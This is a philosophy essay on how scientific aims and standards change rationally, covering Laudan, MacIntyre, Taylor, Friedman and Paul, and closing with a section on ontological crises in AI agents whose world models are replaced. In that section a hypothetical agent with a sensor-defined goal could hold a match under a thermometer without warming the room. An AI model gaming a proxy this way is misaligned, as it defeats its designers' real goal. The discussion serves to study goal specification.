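McMullin separates two kinds of value that Kuhn put on one list. Accurate prediction and explanation are goals that people value for their own sake and that partly define science. The other values are means to these goals. An astronomer who wants good predictions, for instance, has reason to avoid contradictions. Consistency matters in any search for knowledge, while three other values are particular to science: unifying power, fertility, and the absence of assumptions added only to fit the facts.

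Values of the second kind can be justified in two ways, and McMullin recommends using each to check the other. Historians can find out whether theories with a certain virtue went on to predict and explain well, and philosophers can ask why one would expect them to. McMullin says Kepler and Boyle relied on the philosophical argument when they recommended such virtues, since they had little earlier success to point to. A virtue with a good record but no evident reason behind it might have succeeded by luck, while one that sounds reasonable but has no record might not work in this universe.

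This division keeps the goals fixed, as Worrall wants, while letting scientists test and replace the means, as Laudan wants. McMullin also allows one empirical question about the goals themselves, whether people can achieve them, and he thinks history shows that they can.

But explanation, the goal that caused most of the trouble in Kuhn's examples, is less stable than prediction. McMullin says it is less definite because what counts as understanding nature changes with beliefs about how nature is ordered, as it did in the dispute over gravity. Prediction therefore has a better claim to be the shared measure that Worrall wanted.

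### Judging an aim by its achievability

If people dispute the aim Y in a rule of the form "if you want Y, do X", evidence that X achieves Y cannot settle the dispute, and Laudan has to rely on his tests for aims. One test is whether a new aim fits the exemplary work in its field. Cíntora traces this test to standards of success, chiefly prediction and control, that Laudan assumed without justifying. A creationist who cares more about scripture than about prediction would not accept those standards.

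Critics have also asked where Laudan's ban on unachievable aims comes from. Experience might show that an aim is unachievable, but Siegel objected that it cannot show that people ought not to pursue that aim. If the ban is instead a principle that stands above experience, Laudan has added a new top level to the hierarchy he wanted to remove.

One proposed repair is to deny that the tests for aims have any special status. "Avoid aims that nobody can achieve" then becomes an ordinary rule of scientific method, as open to criticism as the rest. This makes the model more consistent, because every part of it can now be revised. But it also means giving up the hope of using the tests to judge neutrally between communities that reject one another's rules.

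Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, thinks that a naturalist has to accept this consequence. She considers three ways in which the ban on unachievable aims could have authority:

- It may simply be a rule that scientists follow at present. In that case they could stop following it.
- It may be a rule that all good scientists have always followed. Freedman doubts that history would support this, and Laudan himself denied that scientists had always given up an aim because they thought it unachievable.
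- It may be part of what "rational" means. But people who work for world peace, or to end all disease, are not irrational even if they can never fully succeed.

Freedman concludes that the ban has only the authority it gets from scientific practice. A naturalist such as Laudan derives standards from what scientists do, inferring "ought" from "is". But practices differ, so the standards may differ too. Freedman suggests that scientists in some future tradition might even welcome conflict between their theories and their aims, and see no need to resolve it.

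The result is a mild relativism. Scientists within a tradition can have good or bad reasons for changing a theory, method or aim, and they can be mistaken about what their shared standards require. When two traditions have conflicting standards of rationality, neither set of standards settles which tradition is better. Freedman thinks the only thing naturalists lose is an overall ranking of traditions, which they had no right to expect.

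Her argument shows that standards could differ, but not that they have differed enough to leave a choice open. Nothing guarantees that two societies will both count, yet traders from two that do can agree on the number of sheep in a pen. Similarly, two sides may share a standard even though nothing guarantees that they will. Historians would have to look at particular disputes to find out whether they did.

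It is also unclear where one tradition ends and another begins. In Laudan's model, people at neighbouring stages share most of what they believe about science, so each change takes place within a tradition by Freedman's description. But the first and last stages may share very little, so comparing them would mean comparing different traditions.

### Doppelt's objections and Laudan's answer

*“Relativism, naturalism and reticulation” (1987) e os elementos desta análise* (Bassani, 2025) reviews Doppelt's 1986 critique of Laudan's model and Laudan's reply the next year. Doppelt argued that the model relies on a standard of rationality that Laudan never spells out. The closest candidate is coherence, the requirement that theories, methods and aims fit together, but Doppelt thought it too weak to determine which changes scientists should make.

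Newton's gravity illustrates the difficulty. A physicist around 1700 could not consistently hold all three of these opinions:

- a good theory of gravity has to supply a mechanism;
- Newton's theory of gravity is a good theory;
- Newton's theory cannot supply a mechanism.

Giving up any one of them removes the conflict. Most physicists eventually gave up the first. Christiaan Huygens, who admired Newton's mathematics but found the attraction absurd, in effect kept the first and qualified the second. Le Sage denied the third and tried to supply the mechanism with his streams of particles. All three positions are coherent, so coherence is no reason to prefer the one most physicists adopted.

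Bassani replies that Laudan never placed coherence above the other parts of the model. This seems to miss Doppelt's point that coherence decides too little. Laudan could have given a better reply, which is that physicists also had evidence. Later physicists pointed out that Le Sage's particles should have heated the planets or slowed them down, and coherence does not remove that difficulty. Evidence of this kind can eliminate some of the coherent positions, though it may leave more than one.

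Laudan's general answer to Doppelt was that he had set out to refute the claim that reason can never settle disputes about methods and aims, so he needed to show only that it had settled some. He strongly suspected that at other times scientists had changed their methods and aims without adequate reasons. Doppelt called such a position moderate relativism, and Laudan asked why it was not moderate rationalism.

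How often each kind of change occurs matters more than the label, and neither man tried to count. But Laudan's admission implies that one unjustified step in a long sequence of changes is enough to break the chain of reasons between the first stage and the last.

They also disagreed about losses. A community that gives up an aim may lose something that it once valued and no longer misses. Laudan answered that scientists who abandon an aim because nobody can achieve it lose nothing, since they never had what they were aiming for. This answer works well for the physicians who stopped looking for a treatment that never fails, but less well for phlogiston chemists, who believed that they already had an explanation of why metals are alike. A follower of Lavoisier would say that the explanation was false and therefore no loss. A chemist who still accepted phlogiston would say that it was true,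 and even a chemist who doubted it might regret that the field had stopped looking for a better explanation.

### Bohr and Einstein

*Laudan's Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate* (1990) commends Laudan's model of how scientific aims change for drawing on history without accepting relativism, and for encouraging historians to compare the aims scientists profess with the means they use. The disagreement between Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, which McMullin describes as one about what counts as good science, is a good test of the model. Yet they accepted the same experiments and agreed that quantum theory predicted the results, so by Laudan's account they had enough in common to argue about the aim of science.

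Quantum theory usually gives only the probability that a measurement will have a certain result. Einstein thought that physics should describe what exists whether or not anyone measures it. Bohr thought that a physicist can speak of a particle's position or its momentum only in relation to an arrangement for measuring it, and that no fuller description was possible.

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described two particles that interact and then move far apart. A physicist can work out the position of one by measuring the position of the other, and the same is true of momentum. The three physicists assumed that measuring one particle cannot disturb the other when they are far apart. They concluded that the distant particle must have had a definite position and momentum all along. Quantum theory never assigns it both, so they argued that the theory is incomplete. Bohr replied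 that the choice of measurement affects which of these quantities one can meaningfully attribute to the distant particle.

In 1935, nobody had shown that Einstein's aim was impossible to achieve. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on how closely measurements of two separated particles could match if each result depended only on nearby conditions. Quantum theory predicts that some results will exceed this limit, and experiments since the 1970s have confirmed it. Given some further assumptions that most physicists accept, these findings rule out one thing Einstein wanted, a more complete theory without influences between distant objects.

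The case supports Laudan up to a point. Physicists used a theorem and experiments to criticise an aim, and someone who shared Einstein's hopes had to take the criticism seriously. But the criticism came after both men had died, and it did not discredit everything Einstein wanted. In 1952 David Bohm had published a theory in which particles always have definite positions, but it allows instantaneous influences over any distance. A physicist who shares Einstein's aims now has to decide which part to keep, and neither Bell's theorem nor R1 settles that choice.

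### Whether justified steps justify the whole change

Doppelt describes Laudan as holding that the outcome of a long change is rational if each step was rational, even when nothing is left of the starting point. That does not follow automatically. In some regions, people in each village understand the dialect of the next, but people from opposite ends of the region cannot understand each other. Similarly, each stage of a science can share standards with the next even though the first and last stages share none.

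Piecemeal change can go wrong, as in a hypothetical community that marks theories out of ten for explanation and prediction. The community first gives explanation 70 per cent of the weight, later weights the two equally, and finally gives prediction 70 per cent.

| Theory | Explanation | Prediction | Total at 70:30 | Total at 50:50 | Total at 30:70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
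| B | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

The community starts with A and adopts B when somebody proposes it, because B scores 6.4 to A's 6.2. Its members are impressed by how well the new predictions turn out and decide to weight the two tasks equally. They then move from B to C, which scores 6.5 to B's 6.0. More success with prediction persuades them to give it 70 per cent of the weight, and they move from C to D, which scores 7.6 to C's 7.1.

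Each time the community chose a theory, the choice was correct by the standards it held at the time. But D, the theory it ended up with, is the best in the table only by the final standards. By the original standards, D is the worst, well below the theory the community started with.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the weights changed. If the founders would have made the same changes given the same experience, they disapprove of D only because of what they did not know. If their successors merely came to favor what they were good at, each change of theory was reasonable but the changes of standard were not, and D's high mark offers little reassurance. So the reasons for changing the weights need as much scrutiny as the reasons for changing the theories.

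Ordinary errors also accumulate. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being an improvement, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are improvements is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so someone who checked each step and found it reasonable could not infer that every step was right. It does not follow that the final stage is probably worse than the first, since one large improvement can outweigh several small mistakes and later scientists can correct earlier ones.

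A measure that lasts throughout the sequence would help with both problems. Every move in the table improved prediction, from 2 to 5 to 8 to 10, and the founders gave prediction some weight, so they would have to admit that D is better in that respect. The physicians who replaced bleeding with bark are in a stronger position. Their first and last generations describe their aims differently, but both count how many patients recover and would rather nine in ten recover than seven.

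Such a measure has to last only as long as the change that people want to judge, not permanently as Worrall required, and it has to matter to people at both ends of that change. Laudan's model guarantees only that people at neighbouring stages can argue with each other. If the only measure common to both ends is one that the founders thought minor, as in the table, every step can be well argued and the founders could still reasonably call the whole change a loss.

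## Judging a change of standards from before it, after it, or by the passage between

When a community's standards change greatly, its founders may call the outcome a loss while their successors call it a gain. A historian could accept either verdict, or she could instead examine how the community got from one set of standards to the other. Several philosophers have developed this third approach because the two simpler ones have obvious weaknesses.

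### Before and after

People who judge a change in advance have only the concepts and standards they already hold, and sometimes they cannot state the proposal in those terms. Friedman (2002) points out in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science* that nobody could have written down the variably curved geometry of general relativity before Bernhard Riemann developed the mathematics in the nineteenth century. A follower of Newton in 1700 therefore could not have rejected Einstein's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurability, Kuhn came to a similar view late in his career. He held that scientists can understand certain statements only after someone has introduced the theory they belong to, and that these statements are nonsense in the older vocabulary.

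But people can also object to a change they understand well. A follower of Descartes in 1690 could have understood that physicists might one day stop asking what causes gravity, and he would have called that a loss. An objection made in advance deserves less weight the more it depends on ignorance of what came later, but his depends on so little that later physicists cannot dismiss it on those grounds.

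People who judge a change of standards afterwards have the advantage of having seen what both theories can do. In the eleventh chapter of his 1962 book, Kuhn explained why their approval of the change is still weak evidence. After each revolution, scientists rewrite their textbooks and mention only the parts of earlier work that they can present as contributions to current problems. Students then get the impression that scientists have always pursued today's aims.

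Kuhn's example was a remark by Newton, who said Galileo had discovered that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo did find the relation between distance and time, but he seldom mentioned forces and did not explain the fall by a uniform force. Newton credited him with answering a question he had not asked, which hides a change in what physicists wanted to know about falling bodies.

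Such histories can mislead even an excellent physicist. Steven Weinberg, who shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, was one of Kuhn's sharper critics. Yet he admits in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* that Kuhn's 1978 book on the origins of quantum theory convinced him that he had read the past in this way, by assuming that Max Planck was doing in 1900 what modern textbooks describe.

Kuhn did not object to this as a way of teaching, since students of physics need to learn physics, not its history. But he thought it left scientists unusually blind to what is lost in a revolution, and he asked whether the winners would ever call their victory anything less than progress. If the supporters of phlogiston had won, they would presumably have praised the outcome in their textbooks too, so the winners' approval doesn't help to show that the right side won.

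### Knowing both sides

*More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) recounts an example by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre which suggests that someone who knows both sets of standards equally well is no better placed to judge between them. A woman in Ireland in 1700 belongs to both the native Irish community and that of the English settlers. In Irish she calls a place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, and in English she calls it Londonderry, a name that presupposes the settlement is legitimate. The settlers think they have acquired land that belonged to nobody, while the Irish think the settlers have seized land that nobody may own. Understanding both positions completely does not give her a third position from which to decide between them.

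Corfield adds the case of a Chinese scholar of 1600, trained on the classic *Nine Chapters*, who learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries and has to decide which is the better kind of mathematics. Mathematicians today could translate both into the language of set theory and check whether each result is correct, but they could not learn from the translation whether a result was worth proving. A common language can thus remove misunderstanding without resolving the disagreement about standards.

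MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Michael Friedman all looked for a better basis for judgment in the passage from the old standards to the new. Each discussed the change from Aristotle's account of motion to Galileo's, so their proposals can be compared on a single case.

Aristotle's followers held that whatever moves has a mover. On their view, a stone falls because its natural place is at the centre of the universe, but a thrown stone travels against its nature, so something has to keep pushing it after it leaves the hand. Aristotle suggested that the surrounding air does this. In the fourteenth century, Jean Buridan proposed instead that the thrower gives the stone an "impetus".

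Galileo held that a body moving horizontally keeps moving at the same speed unless something hinders it. He combined this motion with the motion of falling. In modern notation, a stone thrown horizontally at speed *v* travels a distance *x* = *vt* in time *t* and drops by *y* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration of falling bodies. Eliminating *t* gives *y* = (*g*/2*v*²)*x*², the equation of a parabola. The calculation includes no mover that keeps the stone going.

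### MacIntyre: explaining the predecessor

MacIntyre began *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) with an example from private life, in which a man who believed his colleagues valued him is suddenly dismissed. He needs a truer opinion of his colleagues, but he also needs to understand how he could have been so wrong, or he will have no reason to trust his new opinion either. MacIntyre thought sciences recover from a crisis in the same way. A successful new theory explains why scientists had to give up its predecessor, and also why the predecessor was credible until then.

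MacIntyre later set out three requirements, as Lutz explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019). The new account must solve the problems that caused the crisis and explain why the old account was open to that kind of failure. Its supporters must also be able to fit the solution and the explanation into a continuous history of their tradition.

Galileo's theory does well by this test. Aristotle's followers could not find what keeps a thrown stone moving because there is no such thing. Their principle was credible because friction stops most moving things people see, such as a cart when the horse stops pulling. It worked well enough for carts but failed for projectiles, where friction matters less.

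An Aristotelian could hardly have refused the first requirement, since the motion of projectiles was an old and acknowledged puzzle in his school. He could more easily resist the explanation of his error, because he could offer an explanation of Galileo's error in return. He might say that Galileo ignores the air, the shapes of bodies and their natures, and so describes an imaginary motion, which is why his mathematics fits it so neatly. This was a respectable reply in 1640, because cannonballs meet so much air resistance that their real paths are far from parabolas. The reply became weaker as physicists learned to calculate the resistance and add it to Galileo's account.

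MacIntyre also wrote that a successful theory "introduces new standards of evaluating the past", which raises the suspicion that its supporters are judging it by its own standards. A convert to a sect may be able to explain fully why he used to find its teachings absurd (he was too proud to see the truth) and why his old friends still do. The first requirement separates Galileo's case from the convert's. Aristotle's followers had recorded their difficulty with projectiles long before anyone offered them a new theory, whereas the convert may have discovered his pride only after he joined.

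MacIntyre's kind of history also differs from the textbook kind. Lutz reports that for MacIntyre natural science can be rational only if people can write true history. A textbook that leaves out the puzzle about projectiles, or credits Galileo with Newton's question, is not true history, even if it makes present-day science look good.

MacIntyre did not think that passing his test makes a theory final. He compared two characters who discover that they have misread the people around them. Jane Austen's Emma replaces a mistaken view with one she takes to be correct, while Hamlet comes to doubt his whole way of judging. MacIntyre thought philosophers had usually been like Emma, when they should have admitted that even their idea of a good explanation might change again.

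### Taylor: errors that cannot be put back

Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* builds on MacIntyre's essay. He thinks people despair of settling deep disputes because they look for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that suffice to prove one of them right. He recommends asking instead whether the move from one view to the other is a gain, and whether the reverse move could be one too. The claim is only comparative, so a good argument for moving from Aristotle to Galileo need not show that Galileo was right, and it may have no force for someone who holds a third view.

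His clearest examples come from everyday life. A lecturer walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow spots. She rubs her eyes, looks again carefully, and still sees it. She trusts the second look more than the first, even though what she sees in it is less likely, because she knows that rubbing her eyes and looking carefully removes mistakes. In another example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he has vaguely assumed that nobody can feel both. Once he sees that people can, his doubt disappears. The change improves his understanding by removing a confusion, so reversing it could not also be an improvement.

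This works for science when both sides would agree that something is an error, such as the contradiction that Galileo exposed with his two stones tied together. His whole theory of motion is harder to describe in this way. Saying that Aristotle's followers confused the question of what keeps a body moving with the question of what changes its motion already assumes that Galileo was right. They had no reason to separate the questions unless steady motion needs no cause, which is what he was asking them to believe.

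Taylor uses a different argument for the scientific revolution as a whole. On his account, the older natural philosophers wanted to grasp the order in which everything has its proper place, and to live in harmony with it. Their successors wanted to understand nature as a mechanic understands an engine, because that kind of understanding brings the power to predict and control. He concedes that if the gods had debated these aims on Olympus before either side had any results, neither aim would have won.

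He argues that the success of the new science broke the deadlock. The older philosophers had always known that craftsmen discover useful tricks, but they believed such knowledge could never become exact or general, because material things embody their forms only roughly. When it did, they could not explain why. They also could not call it irrelevant, because all human beings need to find their way about in the world and count the ability to do so as a kind of knowledge.

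The argument removes one of the old reasons for thinking little of practical knowledge, but an Aristotelian could accept it and keep his aim. He might agree that the mechanics had learned a great deal but say they had neglected what matters most, which is how to live in the order of things. Taylor mentions that ecological critics now say something similar about technological civilisation. He concludes that an increase in our powers is a gain in knowledge "in some sense", which an opponent can grant without conceding much. Most of the success also came after the people concerned had made their choice, so neither side in 1640 could have cited the steam engine as evidence.

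Taylor thinks a change of moral standards can have the same structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, a French crowd watched the prolonged torture and execution of a parricide. The spectators disliked suffering, but they also believed that society mirrors the order of the universe, and that a horrible crime upsets this order until an equally horrible punishment restores it. People who stopped believing this still disliked suffering but had lost a reason for overriding that dislike. A defender of the old punishments would have had to defend a picture of the universe, and evidence bears more directly on such a picture than on how much a value should count.

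### Friedman: a path the other side could follow

Friedman set out a third proposal in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) and in his 2002 article. He starts from the idea that some parts of a theory make the rest testable. For example, Newton's law of gravitation describes how strongly bodies accelerate towards each other, but an acceleration has to be relative to something, and only Newton's laws of motion determine what. When a revolution changes such framework principles, scientists lose the shared background that ordinary testing requires.

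Kuhn's later defence of science does not satisfy Friedman. Kuhn said that science has become better and better at matching predictions to measurements, and Friedman agrees that nobody seriously doubts this. But he thinks it shows only that scientists have found efficient means to one end. He wants to know whether people on opposite sides of a revolution could have reasoned with each other from principles they both accepted.

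Friedman answers partly by looking back from the new framework, which usually contains the old one as an approximate special case. Close to the earth's surface, heavy bodies do fall in nearly straight lines towards the earth's centre, as Aristotle said, and an observer can still plot the stars as if they lay on a sphere around her. Friedman admits that this helps only those who already have the new framework. He also accepts Kuhn's point that the old laws, when derived from the new framework, no longer mean what they did.

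In the forward-looking part of his answer, scientists reach the new framework by transforming old concepts step by step. Galileo kept Aristotle's idea that some motions are natural and need no further cause, but changed which motions counted as natural. In Galileo's theory, steady horizontal motion was motion in a circle around the earth's centre, like the natural circular motion Aristotle had attributed to the heavens. Over 100 metres such a circle departs from a straight line by less than a millimetre, so Galileo could treat the path as straight. His successors dropped the circle and made straight-line motion the natural kind. An Aristotelian could have understood Galileo's step without first learning Newton's physics.

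He could also have understood the new framework and declined to adopt it, and Friedman does not claim otherwise. In his account, philosophers help by making the new framework a reasonable option to consider, as Descartes did when he reworked Aristotelian notions of matter and substance to suit the new physics. This is much less than showing that the option is better. An Aristotelian could also refuse outright the other half of the test, keeping the old theory as a special case. Physicists kept his description of how stones fall but discarded his account of what falling is for, so someone who considered the purpose the important part would not feel that physicists had preserved the theory at all.

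Friedman's more recent case is harder to reject, because the two sides had more in common. Einstein imagined measuring a rotating disk with small rods. Under his 1905 theory, a moving rod shrinks along its direction of motion. Rods laid along the edge shrink and rods along a radius do not, so more of them fit round the edge than Euclid's geometry allows. If the edge moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, each edge rod shrinks to 80 per cent of its length, and the measured circumference is π/0.8, or about 3.93, times the diameter.

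Einstein concluded that the geometry of the disk is not Euclid's. He was drawing on Hermann von Helmholtz, who had argued in the nineteenth century that the behaviour of rigid rods reveals the geometry of space. But Henri Poincaré had argued that scientists are free to keep Euclid's geometry, which is simpler, and adjust their physics to fit. A physicist in 1912 who agreed with Poincaré could follow every step of Einstein's argument and still conclude that he was wrong to infer the geometry from the rods. Physicists already knew this debate, so they could take part in it without a conversion, but nothing in it obliged them to side with Helmholtz.

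Friedman also regards successive frameworks as members of a converging series. Van Dyck (2008), in *Dynamics of Reason and the Kantian Project*, objects that Friedman cannot justify this. If the frameworks converge because they are getting closer to reality, Friedman has given up his Kantian view that frameworks come before any knowledge of objects. Van Dyck thinks that Friedman's alternative, an ideal that guides reason but is never reached, cannot support the convergence either. Mormann, in *A place for pragmatism in the dynamics of reason?*, thinks Friedman underestimates the practical side of scientific reasoning. If practical purposes help to decide between frameworks, people with different purposes may reasonably decide differently.

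### Paul: choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul examines a similar difficulty in the life of one person. She describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without them, as tasting a durian teaches her what durians taste like, and that also change what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child, and her most vivid one is an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all say that they love their new lives and that no human can understand what being a vampire is like.

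The usual theory of rational choice tells a person to estimate how probable each outcome is and how much she would value it, and then to choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul thinks it fails here, if the person wants to choose by what her own life would be like. Suppose these are the true values, on a scale of ten, for someone considering such a change:

| Option | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
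|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 6 | 2 |
| Change | 3 | 9 |

She cannot fill in the second row, because she does not know what the changed life is like. Even if somebody gave her the numbers, she would prefer to stay if she used one column and to change if she used the other, and she could not learn from either column which one to use. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she asks instead whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she would become.

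The columns correspond to judging a revolution from before it and from after it. Kuhn's language also suggests the comparison, since he spoke of scientists being converted. Imre Lakatos disliked the word, and in *Science as Successful Prediction* he hoped to present revolutions as rational progress instead, but Kuhn kept it. In a 1969 passage that McMullin quotes, Kuhn said that good reasons and translation can prepare the way, but that "neither good reasons nor translation constitute conversion". For him, a scientist has to find herself thinking in the new language and no longer translating into her own, and she cannot make this happen simply by deciding to.

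The unconverted scientist lacks a skill, comparable to fluency, and a sense of which problems are worth the trouble. Neither is as inaccessible as the taste of a durian is to someone who has never eaten one. The best evidence is Kuhn's own experience. As a graduate student in the 1940s he found parts of Aristotle's physics absurd, until he realised that Aristotle's word for motion also covers growth and changes of quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how the text then suddenly made sense to him. He had learned to think as an Aristotelian without coming to believe Aristotle or to want what Aristotle wanted. A scientist can therefore understand a way of thinking without preferring it, whereas Paul's cases are difficult because understanding and preference arrive together.

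Argument can also give a scientist much more to go on than it can give a prospective parent. Poisson could wait to see whether the bright spot appeared before changing any of his views. A physicist can try out a new framework for a summer and then return to the old one. But argument cannot give her, in advance, the experience of finding the new problems absorbing. She can learn from it that people who make the change usually find them absorbing, but not whether they are right to do so.

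### Replies to Paul

Some of Paul's critics say that a person can know how good an outcome would be without knowing what it is like. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that other people's testimony can provide this knowledge, as when parents tell a friend how having children has gone for them. For a scientist considering a new paradigm, the corresponding testimony would come from scientists who have already adopted it.

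Such reports need careful handling, as Harman showed in an earlier paper (2009) on the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Parents who decide against treating their baby's deafness may correctly predict that they will be glad later, because they will love the person their child has become and will not wish for a different one, but this does not show that they decided well. Testimony is better evidence when it concerns something the listener already values. An astronomer has reason to listen to a convert who reports that the new theory predicts eclipses more accurately, but not to one who reports only that he no longer misses the old questions.

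Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2015 that a woman who does not want children can rationally decline to have them because of what she cares about now, even if motherhood would change her mind. If she is right, people who hold an older standard need not defer to the people they would become, and Descartes' followers did not have to give up the question of what causes gravity just because later generations would be content without an answer.

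Richard Pettigrew tries to defend the usual theory of choice by treating ignorance of one's own future values like any other uncertainty. If the woman in the table thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the change would be worth 9 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 1, she can give it an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1, or 6.6. Paul objects that someone who decides from statistics about other people is no longer making the choice from her own point of view.

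In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person resolve the conflict between the columns by taking a weighted average of the values she holds at different times. If her present preferences get a share *w* of the weight, staying scores 6*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 4*w* and changing scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*, so she should change if *w* is less than 0.7. But she still has to choose *w*, and her present and later selves may disagree about that too. Two scientific communities would have the same trouble agreeing on how much weight to give each community's standards.

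Agnes Callard questions the picture of a single leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work gradually towards values they do not yet fully hold. A student takes a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in it to love, though so far she mostly hears noise. She can't yet say what is good about the music, but she has a reason to keep listening, and that reason becomes clearer as she learns. An astronomer around 1550 may have been in the student's position if he admired Copernicus' system but could not have said exactly why its order was worth a conflict with physics.

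Callard's account makes gradual changes of value easier to understand as rational, but a student can come to appreciate astrology just as gradually. She may learn to find meaning in charts that once looked arbitrary, and each lesson may make sense to her in light of the one before. If she began because she wanted to know what would happen to her, she can still compare the forecasts with what did happen. If the lessons have also taught her to stop caring about prediction, she will have to recall her original aim to see why that comparison matters.

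## Value change in an artificial agent whose world model is replaced

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its programmers may have to describe the goal in terms of the agent's world model, its representation of what things exist and how they behave. If the agent later adopts a better model, that model may not contain the things the goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis.

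His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. Quantum physics has no clearly defined atoms in the classical sense, so an agent that adopts a quantum model has to translate its goal before it can plan.

People go through something similar. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to find a new basis for that goal.

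Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain available whatever model it adopts. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about changes in the world, and the readings are only a proxy for those changes. For example, an agent whose goal was a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could hold a match under the thermometer without warming the room.

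### A map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc proposed that the agent match each state in its new model with states in its old one and then use the old utilities, which are numbers measuring how desirable the states are. Let φ(*o* | *s*) be the probability with which the map assigns the new state *s* to the old state *o*. The utility of *s* is then

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) U₀(*o*),

where U₀ gives the old utilities and the sum covers all the old states.

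De Blanc worked with simple models in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions change the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. A good map between the old and new models preserves this behaviour. To test a map, we translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back with a second map. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. He measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, then searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

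He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map in ten runs matched each new end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and the other squares got 0, as most people would expect. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would have been about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

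De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also has a problem that does not appear in the corridor example, because the corridor's two ends behave differently.

Suppose a museum owns an original painting and a copy, and its robot's camera cannot tell them apart. One hangs on the wall and the other is in a cupboard. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or swap them. Its old model has two states, "original on the wall", with a utility of 1, and "copy on the wall", with a utility of 0. Its new model describes paintings only as arrangements of atoms. In state P one arrangement hangs on the wall, and in state Q the other does. Two maps preserve the behaviour of these states perfectly:

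| Map | Utility of P | Utility of Q | What the robot does in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P means "original on the wall" and Q means "copy on the wall" | 1 | 0 | Waits |
| P means "copy on the wall" and Q means "original on the wall" | 0 | 1 | Swaps the paintings |

Under either map, waiting leaves the state alone, swapping changes it to the other one, and the camera shows the same picture throughout. Both maps therefore have a total mismatch of zero, and a search from random starting values could end at either, yet they give the robot opposite preferences. The names of the states can't be used to choose between the maps, because de Blanc required that labels make no difference. If the robot averaged the two results, P and Q would each have a utility of 0.5, and it would no longer prefer either painting.

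A curator would ask which painting the artist had worked on, but De Blanc's models describe how states behave, not where things came from. Programmers could add such histories to a robot's models if they knew in advance which ones mattered.

### Concepts that are certain to carry over

Some concepts are safer than others when an agent's world model is replaced. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so someone who knows its value can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever Bob's variable is.

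Alice can be certain only if each observation alone determines her variable. Bob could use the first observation itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be recoverable from that observation alone. The same argument applies to the other observation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this condition is also sufficient, and that a version of the result holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

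Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can learn the temperature from any large part of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help us predict the details of a distant part. An agent with a goal about temperature therefore has a good chance of finding the same quantity in its new model. The museum robot lacks this advantage because nothing it observes determines which painting is the original.

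Wentworth and Lorell ask the same question about scientific concepts, which scientists want to keep using under future paradigms. Their theorem requires the old and new theories to agree about the observations, and successive scientific theories usually disagree about some of them. Scientists could restrict the theorem to the observations on which the theories agree, but even then it would show only that the new theory contains enough information to recover an old concept, not that the concept still matters. For example, a physicist could use Newton's theory to calculate a stone's "natural place" in Aristotle's sense and have no use for the result.

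### Theories, methods and aims in an agent

Others have compared agents with scientific communities. Pärnpuu divides ontological crises into kinds that philosophers of science will recognise. In the easiest cases, a law connects the old concept with the new one, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. In harder cases, one old concept corresponds to many new ones. Pain, for example, may involve different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. In the hardest cases, the concepts are incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense, and Pärnpuu thinks an agent would then need some understanding of both theories. The online essay *Value systematization* compares the way people unify their values with the way physicists made Newton's mechanics a special case of general relativity.

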